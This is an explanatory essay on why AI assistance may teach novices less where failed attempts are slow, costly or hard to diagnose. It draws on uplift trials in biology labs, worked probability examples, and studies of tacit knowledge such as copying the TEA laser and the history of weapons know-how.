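# How the cost of a failed attempt limits what AI assistance can teach a novice

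## Uplift, know-how and the cost of a failed attempt

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI assistance than similar people do without it. Economists study it in office work, and education researchers study it in classrooms. Biosecurity researchers study it in laboratories because they worry that an AI model could help an untrained person do dangerous work that used to require an expert. Many of these studies focus on novices, people with little or no hands-on experience of the task.

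Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, outscore human experts on written biology tests. Yet when the research organisation Active Site ran a 153-person laboratory trial of such models with novices, the models did not significantly help them finish the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the result.

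One possible explanation is that people learn practical skills partly by failing, and an assistant can explain a failure only after it happens. In *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay on laboratory work, Olvera attributes a biologist's competence to repetition, mentorship and "thousands of small failures". A beginner at programming may fail and get an explanation hundreds of times in a week, while a beginner who can fail only three times gets three explanations. If this hypothesis is right, AI assistance should teach novices a lot in fields where failures are quick, safe and inexpensive, and less as failures become slower, more dangerous or more expensive. Large gains in a field where failures are ruinous would count against it.

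The cost of failure may not explain why LLMs didn't uplift novices in Active Site's trial. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants try each task as often as they liked, so failed attempts took time but cost them no money. Bad advice is a simpler explanation, since a wrong answer teaches little even if another attempt is free. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's chat transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models of mid-2025 often gave incorrect advice, even on steps that a person could complete at a computer. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

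### How trials measure uplift

Researchers disagree about what "uplift" covers. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, whereas the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the term for changes between one version of a model and the next, a comparison that involves no human. The word also implies improvement, but a trial can find no effect or a harmful one.

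In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write to an imaginary boss about it. Only some had an AI assistant. Among the less educated participants, those with the assistant scored 1.242 standard deviations higher than those without it (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread), and that difference is the uplift.

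The control arm is the group that works without the AI assistance being tested, and a trial's result depends heavily on what that group can use instead. In the Active Site trial, the control arm could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but no language models. The trial therefore measured what the models added to the ordinary internet, which is a harder test than comparing them with no resources at all.

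When the outcome is success or failure, researchers often report a risk ratio, which is the success rate of the assisted group divided by that of the control arm. On the trial's cell-culture task, which meant keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the assisted group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm. The risk ratio was about 1.25, and the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. A risk ratio does not show the baseline success rate. A rise from 1% to 2% gives the same ratio, 2, as a rise from 40% to 80%.

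The term "novice" covers a wide range of experience. Hong and colleagues admitted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which studied work done on a computer, relied on self-reported backgrounds. Its novices included ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 with scientific or technical training who could program in Python. Someone in the second group may know no biology but have years of practice at troubleshooting.

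OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as part of daily work in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle physical samples. Written tests tend to leave these out, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing uplift on a written test directly with uplift in a wet lab. The review also recommends measuring recovery from failure separately from planning and physical execution.

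To study dangerous work, researchers use a proxy task, which is harmless but needs similar skills. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience to make common bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The researchers wanted to observe "real uplift", their term for a gain in practical competence as distinct from a gain in knowledge.

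### Tacit knowledge

The distinction between competence and knowledge rests on the older idea of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has written down or that words convey poorly. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". He gave the example of a familiar face, which most people can pick out of a crowd without being able to explain how.

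In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could be written down but is not, perhaps because the expert is keeping it secret or doesn't realise that a beginner would need to be told. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person acquires it by taking part in the group's life. Riding a bicycle through traffic requires some collective knowledge, because the rider has to know what other road users expect. Collins also says that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable.

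*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's theory, notes that he ranks three kinds of tacit knowledge as weak, medium and strong in their resistance to being made explicit. The medium kind, bodily skill, is hard to learn from text. Polanyi gave a formula for keeping a bicycle upright, relating the curve of the path to the rider's speed and angle of lean. A fast enough robot might ride by it, but no human can, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off. An AI assistant could in principle supply a great deal of relational knowledge, the weak kind, in a paragraph, because someone need only have mentioned it somewhere in the model's training data. Bodily skill takes practice, so how hard it is to acquire depends on the cost of each failed attempt.

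An observer can't easily tell which kind of tacit knowledge a struggling novice lacks. Collins observes that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to the person experiencing them. Saying that a novice lacked tacit knowledge is therefore a weak explanation of a failed experiment until someone specifies what was missing.

Biologists also dispute how much know-how a beginner needs. One reader who had worked with DNA replied to Olvera's essay that basic coordination and familiarity with the standard instruments are enough for most of the work. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a similar case at length in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They object to using one label for both routine manual technique, which people learn in days or weeks, and expert judgement, which can take years.

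### What a failure costs

An attempt is one complete try at a task, ending in success or failure. The cost of a failed attempt has several parts, which do not always increase together.

Money and materials are the most visible costs of a failed attempt. A failed experiment uses up samples and chemicals that somebody has to buy again, while a program that doesn't work uses only a little electricity. Who pays matters as much as the amount. When a trial's organisers supply the materials, participants can fail more often than a beginner spending their own money could, so the trial may overstate how many attempts such a beginner would get.

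Waiting time is harder for an organiser to remove. The bacterial task at Los Alamos took about three days, and the first two generally ended with an overnight wait to see whether anything had grown. Each stage depended on the one before, and a mistake made in the morning might stay hidden until the next day. At three days each, a novice could make about seven attempts in a month of working days, while a student programmer can run a faulty program that many times in ten minutes.

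Danger differs from expense and delay because a bad enough accident ends the learning altogether. It also limits what researchers can study. Romero-Severson and colleagues put safety first among their criteria for a test task. The task must involve no hazardous materials, and no likely mistake may create any. This is the right rule for a study of untrained people, but it means that wet-lab trials with novices capture the expense and delay of failure much better than the danger.

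*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws a similar contrast for AI systems that do research themselves. In mathematics, checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, and methods that generate and score many candidates have improved results on decades-old open problems. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result is only "partially informative". The argument is about machines, but a human beginner faces the same costs, and no amount of money makes the results fully informative.

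### Failures a learner can diagnose

A failure is diagnosable if the learner can work out its cause from what they observe. This is separate from the failure's cost. Someone guessing at a forgotten password loses almost nothing with each wrong guess but learns only that it was wrong. After a thousand guesses, they have ruled out a thousand passwords and are no better at guessing. A plane crash is a terrible failure, but investigators with a flight recorder can often explain it in detail.

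When a beginner's program crashes, an error message appears within a second or so, often with the line number and the type of mistake. The beginner can paste the message into a chatbot, change the line and run the program again. If the program runs without crashing but prints the wrong total, the beginner has far less information about the mistake, though another try still takes little time.

A beginner's cell culture may die several days after the mistake that killed it. Bacteria may have contaminated it, the incubator may have drifted off temperature, or the beginner may have handled the cells too roughly, and by then little evidence remains to tell these causes apart. Olvera writes that people working alone might not understand such failures for weeks, if ever. A chatbot can list common causes, but it has only the beginner's description to work from, and the beginner did not know what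 to note when the mistake happened.

How hard a failure is to diagnose depends partly on the evidence and partly on the experience of the person reading it. Jia and colleagues estimate that a newcomer needs weeks to months to recognise common laboratory failures with documented fixes, and years to diagnose undocumented ones. An AI assistant could plausibly shorten the first period considerably, because common failures leave signs that other people have described. If a failed experiment leaves no usable signs, better advice can't identify the cause, and the learner must make another attempt or take a measurement that would distinguish the possible causes.

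### Finishing, finishing faster, and learning

Studies of AI assistance often treat three outcomes as one: finishing a task with help, finishing it sooner, and being able to do it later without help. The Active Site trial separates the first two. Novices with language models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier than the control group, but they were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks. They had the models throughout, so the trial didn't test what they could do alone afterwards.

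Psychologists call the third outcome learning and distinguish it from performance, which is what a person achieves at the time with the support available. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, say that research on AI in education blurs the two. They cite a review of 69 studies that set out to investigate "student learning" and reported a large gain in academic performance. They suspect that most of this gain was immediate success at the task.

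AI assistance can improve performance during practice but worsen it on later work without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised scores on mathematics practice by 48%. On a later exam without AI, the same students scored 17% below those who had practised unaided. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the tutor with built-in scaffolding largely removed the harm, and that programmers with AI access had a weaker grasp of an unfamiliar code library afterwards.

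Other experiments suggest the opposite. When Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away, the people who had used it did no worse than the control group, and the less educated among them kept a small advantage of about 0.17 standard deviations. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Those with AI access scored higher on an unaided test right afterwards and, by a smaller margin, a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. In the Argentine study, too, heavy users of the assistant did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard at the task, though diligent people may do better on follow-ups anyway. These results most likely mean that people learn from assistance when they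 still do the work themselves.

These experiments used mathematics exercises, code, emails and essays, where a beginner who fails loses only a few minutes. Failures in the wet-lab trials took far longer, and those trials mostly recorded whether people finished while they still had the assistant. The classroom and laboratory results are therefore hard to compare, because the studies differ in both the time lost to a failed attempt and the outcome measured.

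## How the number of affordable attempts changes the benefit of assistance

An AI assistant can give a beginner advice before an attempt, which raises the chance that it succeeds, or diagnose a failed attempt, which identifies what to change next time. Most chatbots offer both. The hypothesis that assistance helps less where failures are expensive is a claim about diagnosis, because someone who can make only one attempt has no later attempt in which to use it. By contrast, prior advice should help most, in proportional terms, when the beginner has only one attempt.

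Suppose a beginner wants to build a working circuit board by soldering the parts in a kit. Each kit costs $15 and a failed board can't be repaired, so every attempt uses up a kit. With $45, the beginner can make three attempts. If kits cost $45, the same budget allows only one. The examples that follow use textbook probability and invented success rates.

### Advice before an attempt

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no effect on the chances of the next. Then the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is

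1 − (1 − p)^n

Software researchers apply the same idea in pass@k scoring, which credits a model with solving a problem if any of its k tries works.

Let p be 0.10 for a beginner working alone. An assistant explains beforehand how to orient the parts and how long to heat each joint, which raises p to 0.30.

| Attempts | Unaided | With prior advice | Risk ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
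| 1 | 10% | 30% | 3.0 | 20 |
| 3 | 27% | 66% | 2.4 | 39 |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 2.0 | 42 |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 1.5 | 32 |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9% | 1.1 | 12 |

The risk ratio falls with every extra attempt, because unaided beginners keep catching up and no success rate can exceed 100%. The gap in percentage points widens until the fifth attempt and then narrows. A researcher who reports ratios could therefore conclude that prior advice matters most when people get one attempt, while another who reports gaps could conclude from the same data that it matters most when they get five.

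Some beginners will keep buying kits until a board works. On average they need 1/p attempts, which is ten without the assistant and about 3.3 with it. The advice therefore saves them about $100 if a kit costs $15, and about $1,000 if it costs $150. A study that recorded only whether people eventually finished would find no uplift among these beginners, even though the advice cut their spending on kits by two thirds.

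The fall in the risk ratio depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that one unaided beginner in ten can solder and the other nine repeat the same mistake every time, perhaps because they have misread the diagram. Ten attempts then give the same 10% success rate as one. If prior advice raises the share who can solder to three in ten, the risk ratio is 3.0 however many kits people buy. Real beginners probably repeat some mistakes and correct others, so I expect the ratio to fall more slowly than it does in the table.

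### Diagnosis after a failure

Now suppose the assistant offers no advice beforehand and only explains failures. Both learners start with a 0.10 chance of success. After each failed board, the unaided learner works out a little of what went wrong, which raises the chance by 0.05. The aided learner gets a better explanation, which raises it by 0.15.

The chance of success within four attempts is 1 minus the product of the chances of failing each one. For the unaided learner, that product is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75, or about 0.46, which leaves a 54% chance of success. For the aided learner, it is 0.90 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.45, or about 0.18, which leaves 82%.

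| Attempts | Unaided | With diagnosis | Risk ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 23.5% | 32.5% | 1.4 | 9 |
| 3 | 39% | 60% | 1.5 | 21 |
| 4 | 54% | 82% | 1.5 | 28 |
| 6 | 79% | 99% | 1.3 | 20 |

With one attempt, the assistant provides no benefit, because it has no earlier failure to explain. With two attempts, the most the Los Alamos data cover, the gap between assisted and unassisted novices is nine percentage points. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. With four attempts, about 40 people in each group would be enough. A small trial that allows only one or two attempts could easily miss the benefit of an assistant that is very good at diagnosing failures.

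The benefit of diagnosis also shrinks eventually, as unaided learners work things out. The predictions for the two kinds of help are therefore opposite only over the first few attempts. When learners can try almost as many times as they like, almost everyone in either example succeeds in the end, and the assistant mainly saves time.

These results depend on the assistant being better than the learner at explaining failures. If it's impossible to tell from a dead board which joint is faulty, neither learner improves, and extra kits help both equally. A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none, because a learner who replaces a good component has wasted a kit and may distrust a correct step. The chatbots in the Active Site trial gave incorrect advice often enough to make this a realistic worry.

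Results are harder to interpret when an assistant offers both prior advice and diagnosis. Suppose it raises the starting chance to 0.30 and also adds 0.15 after each failure, while the unaided learner still starts at 0.10 and gains 0.05. The risk ratio falls from 3.0 with one attempt to 1.8 with four, much as it would with prior advice alone, even though diagnosis greatly increases the gain from each failure. A falling ratio is therefore poor evidence that diagnosis doesn't matter. A researcher could isolate the effect of diagnosis by letting everyone fail once without help, then giving the assistant to a random half.

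### When failures teach

How much a learner gains from a failure depends on what they can observe, although the examples treat that gain as a fixed number. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls an environment "kind" if what people observe while learning closely matches the situation in which they will use the lesson, and "wicked" if the two differ systematically. The paper presents a conceptual framework and reports no new experiment.

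Their example of a wicked environment is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before its symptoms were obvious. He felt patients' tongues to make his predictions, which always came true because his unwashed hands were giving the patients typhoid. He had plenty of practice and consistent feedback, but each new case made him more confident in a harmful method.

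Milder mismatches are more common. Hogarth and colleagues describe a manager who hires only applicants with high test scores and so never learns how the others would have performed. A beginner who throws away every untidy board without testing it may likewise never discover that many of them work.

More attempts help when results vary at random, because the luck averages out, but they may not help when the feedback is systematically misleading. For example, someone who tests circuit boards on a cool bench could build fifty and still not learn that the solder joints crack inside a hot device. A chatbot that relies on this person's bench results would also miss the problem, unless it has other information showing that heat matters.

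Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately making learning environments kinder. In earlier experiments by Hogarth and Soyer, people who watched the outcomes of a simulated random process one after another then gave quite accurate answers to probability problems that people usually get wrong. Simulation can also let people fail with little loss in a field where failure normally does a lot of damage, provided that the simulated failures resemble the real ones. For example, practising on scrap boards teaches soldering only if the scrap heats up roughly as the real board does.

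Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), examine when experience produces intuition that deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied experts whose quick judgements were impressively good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Their joint review of the research concludes that skilled intuition requires an environment with reliable cues and prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

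Firefighting meets these conditions fairly well. Klein and his collaborators found that experienced commanders at a fire usually considered only one plan, which they checked by imagining how it would play out. Buildings tend to show signs before they collapse, and the commanders had learned these signs over more than a decade. Stock picking fails the first condition, and practice can't make up for the missing cues, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed that price.

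The amount of practice people need varies widely by task. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate of 10,000 hours for a chess master, whereas a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. Learning by failing could therefore take three spoiled boards or several years of work, depending on how many patterns the task contains and how obvious they are.

One of their cases suggests that advice can replace some of this practice. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and drew up a list of cues. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the cues with nurses at another hospital, then turned the list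 into a training programme for newcomers. The programme spread widely, which shows that hospitals found it useful, but not how much practice it saved.

An AI assistant could pass on such a list in seconds, but only after other people had learned the cues through practice and somebody had written them down.

Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that people who succeed by luck tend to overrate their skill. In the soldering example, one unaided beginner in ten succeeds at the first attempt. Most of them would fail if they tried again, but a trial that stops at the first success would count them as having mastered the task.

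### Learners who give up early

A beginner who could make ten attempts may stop after two. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, show how ordinary learning can cause this. People repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. They correct their mistake about an option that at first looks better than it is, because they keep trying it, but they give up on one that looks worse than it is and never find out that they were wrong. Denrell and March call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either.

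*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives a numerical example with an option whose results average zero in the long run. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. If the first two results average +1, the learner's expected overall average is about +0.17. If they average −1, it is about −0.67, because one further result dilutes the early average much less than ten do. When results have a standard deviation of 1, about 59% of learners finish with a negative impression of a neutral option.

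The learner in this example never gives up completely and calculates the average correctly. The bias comes entirely from collecting less evidence after a bad start, and it grows as results become more variable. In fields where failures are expensive, people have a good reason to collect less evidence, so false pessimism should be more common there. That inference goes beyond Denrell's proof, which does not include a price for each attempt.

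The results of both soldering examples change if half the beginners quit after each failure, even if kits are free. In the prior-advice example, 46% of those with advice eventually succeed, compared with 18% of those working alone, and the risk ratio never drops below about 2.5. In the diagnosis example, 32% succeed with diagnosis and 24% without it. The benefit of diagnosis falls to eight percentage points, from 28 when everyone makes four attempts, because many people quit before they can use the explanation.

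An assistant might also persuade people to keep trying. If a beginner with a constant 10% chance of success per attempt would have quit after one failure, but with encouragement makes up to three attempts, the chance of succeeding rises from 10% to 27% without any improvement in technique. Persistence can also be harmful, though. Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning protects people from abandoning good options too soon, but also makes them more likely to stay with bad ones.

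The experimental evidence for the hot stove effect is mixed. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, asked 42 students in Kyoto to choose repeatedly between two unmarked buttons on a screen. In one problem, one button always gave three points and the other gave four points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. The riskier button was better on average, at 3.2 points a press. Over 400 choices, three students pressed it only once, and the students as a group pressed it 48% of the time, compared with 63% in earlier experiments with the same problem.

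Fujikawa concludes that the effect is stronger than the earlier experiments suggested. But the comparison is between separate groups of people, and some students may have preferred a guaranteed payment. A point was worth about a quarter of a US cent, so a bad result cost less than one cent. Several students still avoided the better button almost entirely, so making failure cheap does not guarantee that people will use the extra attempts.

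Experimenters can control the hot stove effect by showing people what the button they didn't press would have paid. Beginners sometimes get similar information by watching someone else try a method they have given up on, without risking another failure themselves.

### Why some people improve and others do not

Even people who keep trying don't always get better. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (*Nature*, 2019), Yin, Wang and colleagues examined long records of repeated failure. One dataset held 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists for the US National Institutes of Health's main research grant from 1985 to 2015. Another covered 58,111 start-ups that had received venture capital. The researchers counted a start-up as a success if it went public or sold for a high price, and as a failure if it had done neither within five years of its first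 investment.

The researchers first tested whether success was a matter of luck. If every attempt had the same chance of success, as in the repeated-attempts formula, people's later failures would be no better than their earlier ones. Reviewers' scores for grant applications improved between the first failure and the last one before success. Start-ups attracted more investment over the same interval, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Yet the runs of failures were longer than luck alone would produce, whereas learning would be expected to shorten them.

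Yin and colleagues built a model in which each attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the preliminary data in a grant application. For each part, a person either reuses the best version from their last k attempts or makes a new one of random quality. The better the existing version, the more likely they are to reuse it. If k is zero, every attempt starts from scratch and nothing improves. If k is very large, quality rises steadily and each new attempt takes less time.

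Between these extremes the model has a sharp threshold. In one simulation, people who drew on only their last attempt stagnated, while those who drew on their last two kept improving. The stagnating group made more changes, but threw away parts that were already good. A novice solderer working this way would redo every joint after each failure, including the sound ones.

The records fit the model in several respects. People who eventually succeeded had failed about as many times as those who gave up, and their first attempts were about equally good. But the time between failures shrank for the people who went on to succeed and did not shrink reliably for the others, a difference visible by the second interval. The researchers could predict eventual success moderately well from only the timing of a scientist's first three failures. Given one scientist who later won a grant and one who never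 did, their method would correctly identify the one who won about 70% of the time.

The evidence on quality is weaker. Among people who later succeeded, start-ups improved significantly between the first and second attempts (p = 0.04), but the improvement in grant applications was not significant (p = 0.09). People who did not later succeed showed no significant improvement in either field.

These findings count against the idea that being able to fail many times is enough, since the number of failures did not distinguish the people who succeeded from those who didn't. They also suggest that diagnosis could help a learner by identifying what to leave unchanged. But the records are observational, and nobody measured how many past attempts each person drew on. A scientist who resubmits quickly may have a larger staff or a more supportive university, and some who disappeared from the data may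 have won money from another funder. Scientists applying for major grants are also far from novices, so a beginner with a soldering iron might cross the threshold much sooner, or not at all.

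## Know-how that written instructions leave out

A learner who can't work out why an attempt failed may be able to ask someone who has already succeeded. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied how much such help mattered to physicists copying a new kind of laser. Security scholars later pointed to the need for this help when they argued that weapons are harder to copy than their written descriptions suggest. Researchers now disagree about whether AI assistants weaken that argument, and the answer depends partly on whether beginners lack information or practice.

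### Copying a laser

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, announced it in early 1970 after keeping it secret for two years. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and a laser laboratory would already own much of it. Someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days, while a more complex version might take several weeks.

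In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Two belonged to the government and five were university departments. He asked each for the names of others, then looked for any he had missed by writing to every physics department in the country and searching grant applications and citations. He interviewed members of all seven in depth, and later did the same at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

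Nobody Harry Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried, using unpublished drafts and internal reports as well as journal articles. A scientist at the laboratory Collins called Origin admitted that a published article contains enough to prove that its authors succeeded, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

Apart from Origin, every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Collins recorded twelve main transfers of information, and in four of them somebody moved to another laboratory for an extended period. Talking to a well-informed person was not enough. Two of his interviewees described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

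Even after a visit, laboratories often failed and had to go back with more questions. The experts could not list everything that mattered because they did not fully know. A scientist at Origin realised that another group's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer, which everyone had thought insignificant. He noticed this only because of his previous experience.

The missing knowledge was sometimes very simple. One British laboratory had equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes, thought the shape had to be extremely precise, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Yet another British laboratory's laser worked with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one worked with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that sharing this information would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The British universities rarely helped each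 other because they felt they were competing, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

An AI assistant could have passed on the information about the banister rail in one sentence if anyone had written it down, but it couldn't have explained the importance of the transformer until someone had noticed it.

The laboratories might have managed without visits if they had made more failed attempts. Origin's scientists had nobody to copy and built their laser by trial and error, while other people assured them that it could not work. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin in building the more complex version. Collins therefore accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without help.

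But another British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, found that it did nothing, could not explain why and gave up. More attempts would have helped only if the group could learn from them. Even good lasers were erratic, and one scientist said that the big ones might work one day in five, so a builder whose laser failed on a given day could not easily tell a faulty design from bad luck.

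Collins did not count attempts, so his study can't show how many failed attempts a visit saved. He also had no comparison group working without help, because everyone could ask for it. He acknowledges that he chose a field likely to illustrate his argument. The technology was new, so physicists had not picked up the relevant habits as students.

Some of the trouble came from authors who left things out on purpose. A later article on the laser was unusually thorough, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory set out to build the laser from it, but first telephoned the authors to check that the stated tolerances were correct. Collins published before he knew how the attempt ended.

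### Measuring sapphire

A quarter-century later, Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, followed a group of physicists through a long series of failures. They were trying to measure a crystal's quality factor, or Q, which is high if the crystal keeps vibrating for a long time once set in motion. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q. For about 20 years, a team at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for sapphire. Groups in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

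The Western groups had not been trying for all of that time. Collins refers to "some years of effort" and blames missing know-how for at least part of the delay. The Cold War had also kept the scientists apart, and some in the West doubted the Russian results.

To measure Q, a physicist hangs a small cylinder of sapphire from a loop of thread in a vacuum, sets it ringing and records how quickly the vibration fades. Friction in the thread, a loose clamp or leftover air can all drain energy and make the crystal look worse than it is. Very few mistakes make it look better. The physicist can't tell from a low reading alone whether the crystal or the technique is poor.

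In the summer of 1998, a team from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow. One of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow team spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He returned the next summer with another piece, and after another week of work they measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford, using American sapphire and with no Russian present.

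Practice could not have produced a high reading from the faulty crystal. The Glasgow team had almost no way to diagnose its 20 failures from the evidence in its own laboratory, but the person with the notebooks explained them at once when asked by email.

The team said the main thing they learned from Checkhov was patience. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in one morning. He would spend days making tiny changes to the set-up before he believed a disappointing result. His persistence, the opposite of the early giving up that Denrell and March describe, came from knowing that a much better result was possible.

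Checkhov also reduced the time the team lost to failed attempts. The Glasgow team had been pumping air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before every run. He halved that time by accepting a poorer vacuum for trial runs and saving the best vacuum for the final measurement. He also used a very short thread, so fewer set-ups failed for reasons unrelated to the crystal. His visit replaced some of the team's practice, but it also let them practise more in the same number of days.

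Some of what Checkhov knew was hard to put into words. The Russians had written in a book that the thread needed a film of fat, but there are no words for exactly how much. He sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow team copied him and found by trial and error that some people's skin worked much better than others'. One notebook entry reads "switched from George-grease back to Fred-grease".

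In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently reproduced the Russian result, using tungsten wire instead of thread. So repeated attempts could replace a visit in this case too, at least for experienced physicists with time to spare. Collins does not report how many attempts the Australians made.

He recommends that scientists publish the number of attempts an experiment took, both at first and once they had mastered it. Someone who believed people learn to ride a bicycle in one minute would fall off a few times and conclude that bicycles can't be ridden. Similarly, a scientist who expects an experiment to work on the third try may abandon it on the fifth, even though its inventor needed fifty. An AI assistant could easily give a learner this information, but only if researchers recorded it.

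Both studies followed professional physicists, so a novice would probably have needed even more help. The studies also raise a doubt about AI assistants, because a chatbot resembles the informant who had all the details of the laser but had never built one. Two anecdotes from the 1970s are weak evidence, though, and a language model can draw on many people's accounts, while that informant may have had only one. More importantly, Checkhov could watch the Glasgow team at work and correct habits that they would not have thought to mention to a chatbot.

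### Weapons that a country could forget how to make

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They used the historical record and the recollections of weapons designers to argue that some of the necessary skill exists only in people. If the designers retired without training successors, that skill would be lost, and a country that wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent part of the work instead of copying it. They argue that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons in this qualified sense.

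In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their research, MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the first atomic bomb with attempts to copy it. The Soviet Union had a detailed description from a spy inside the American project, yet its copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. Britain's also took longer than the original, even though several of its scientists had worked on the first bomb.

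Neither comparison isolates the effect of know-how. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Britain had people with first-hand experience and still met many practical problems, which suggests that contact with experts is not sufficient. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that their research does not rule out a much faster route to a cruder weapon.

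The present argument about AI has a precedent in interviews with American nuclear weapons designers. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that these did not remove the need for human judgement. They may well have been right, though people whose jobs depend on their judgement have a reason to say so. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, later acknowledged that people can always dispute what tacit knowledge consists of and how much it matters, and that their positions tend to follow their interests.

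The idea still influences work on disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the loss of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make it harder for a country to rebuild a nuclear arsenal.

Scholars of biological weapons asked similar questions after the Soviet Union collapsed, when many weapons scientists lost their jobs and governments worried that they would sell their skills abroad. Vogel (2006), in *Bioweapons proliferation*, examined a former Soviet facility in Kazakhstan and found tacit knowledge hard to use in policymaking. She called for ways to measure how quickly such scientists lose their skills, since a programme to employ them elsewhere is less urgent if they have already forgotten what they knew.

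*Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) compares the American and Soviet state programmes with smaller ones and argues that information and expertise did not guarantee success. Success also depended on how managers organised the work and whether colleagues could learn from each other. Secrecy made such learning harder, because people who may not discuss their work can't easily pass on what they have learned.

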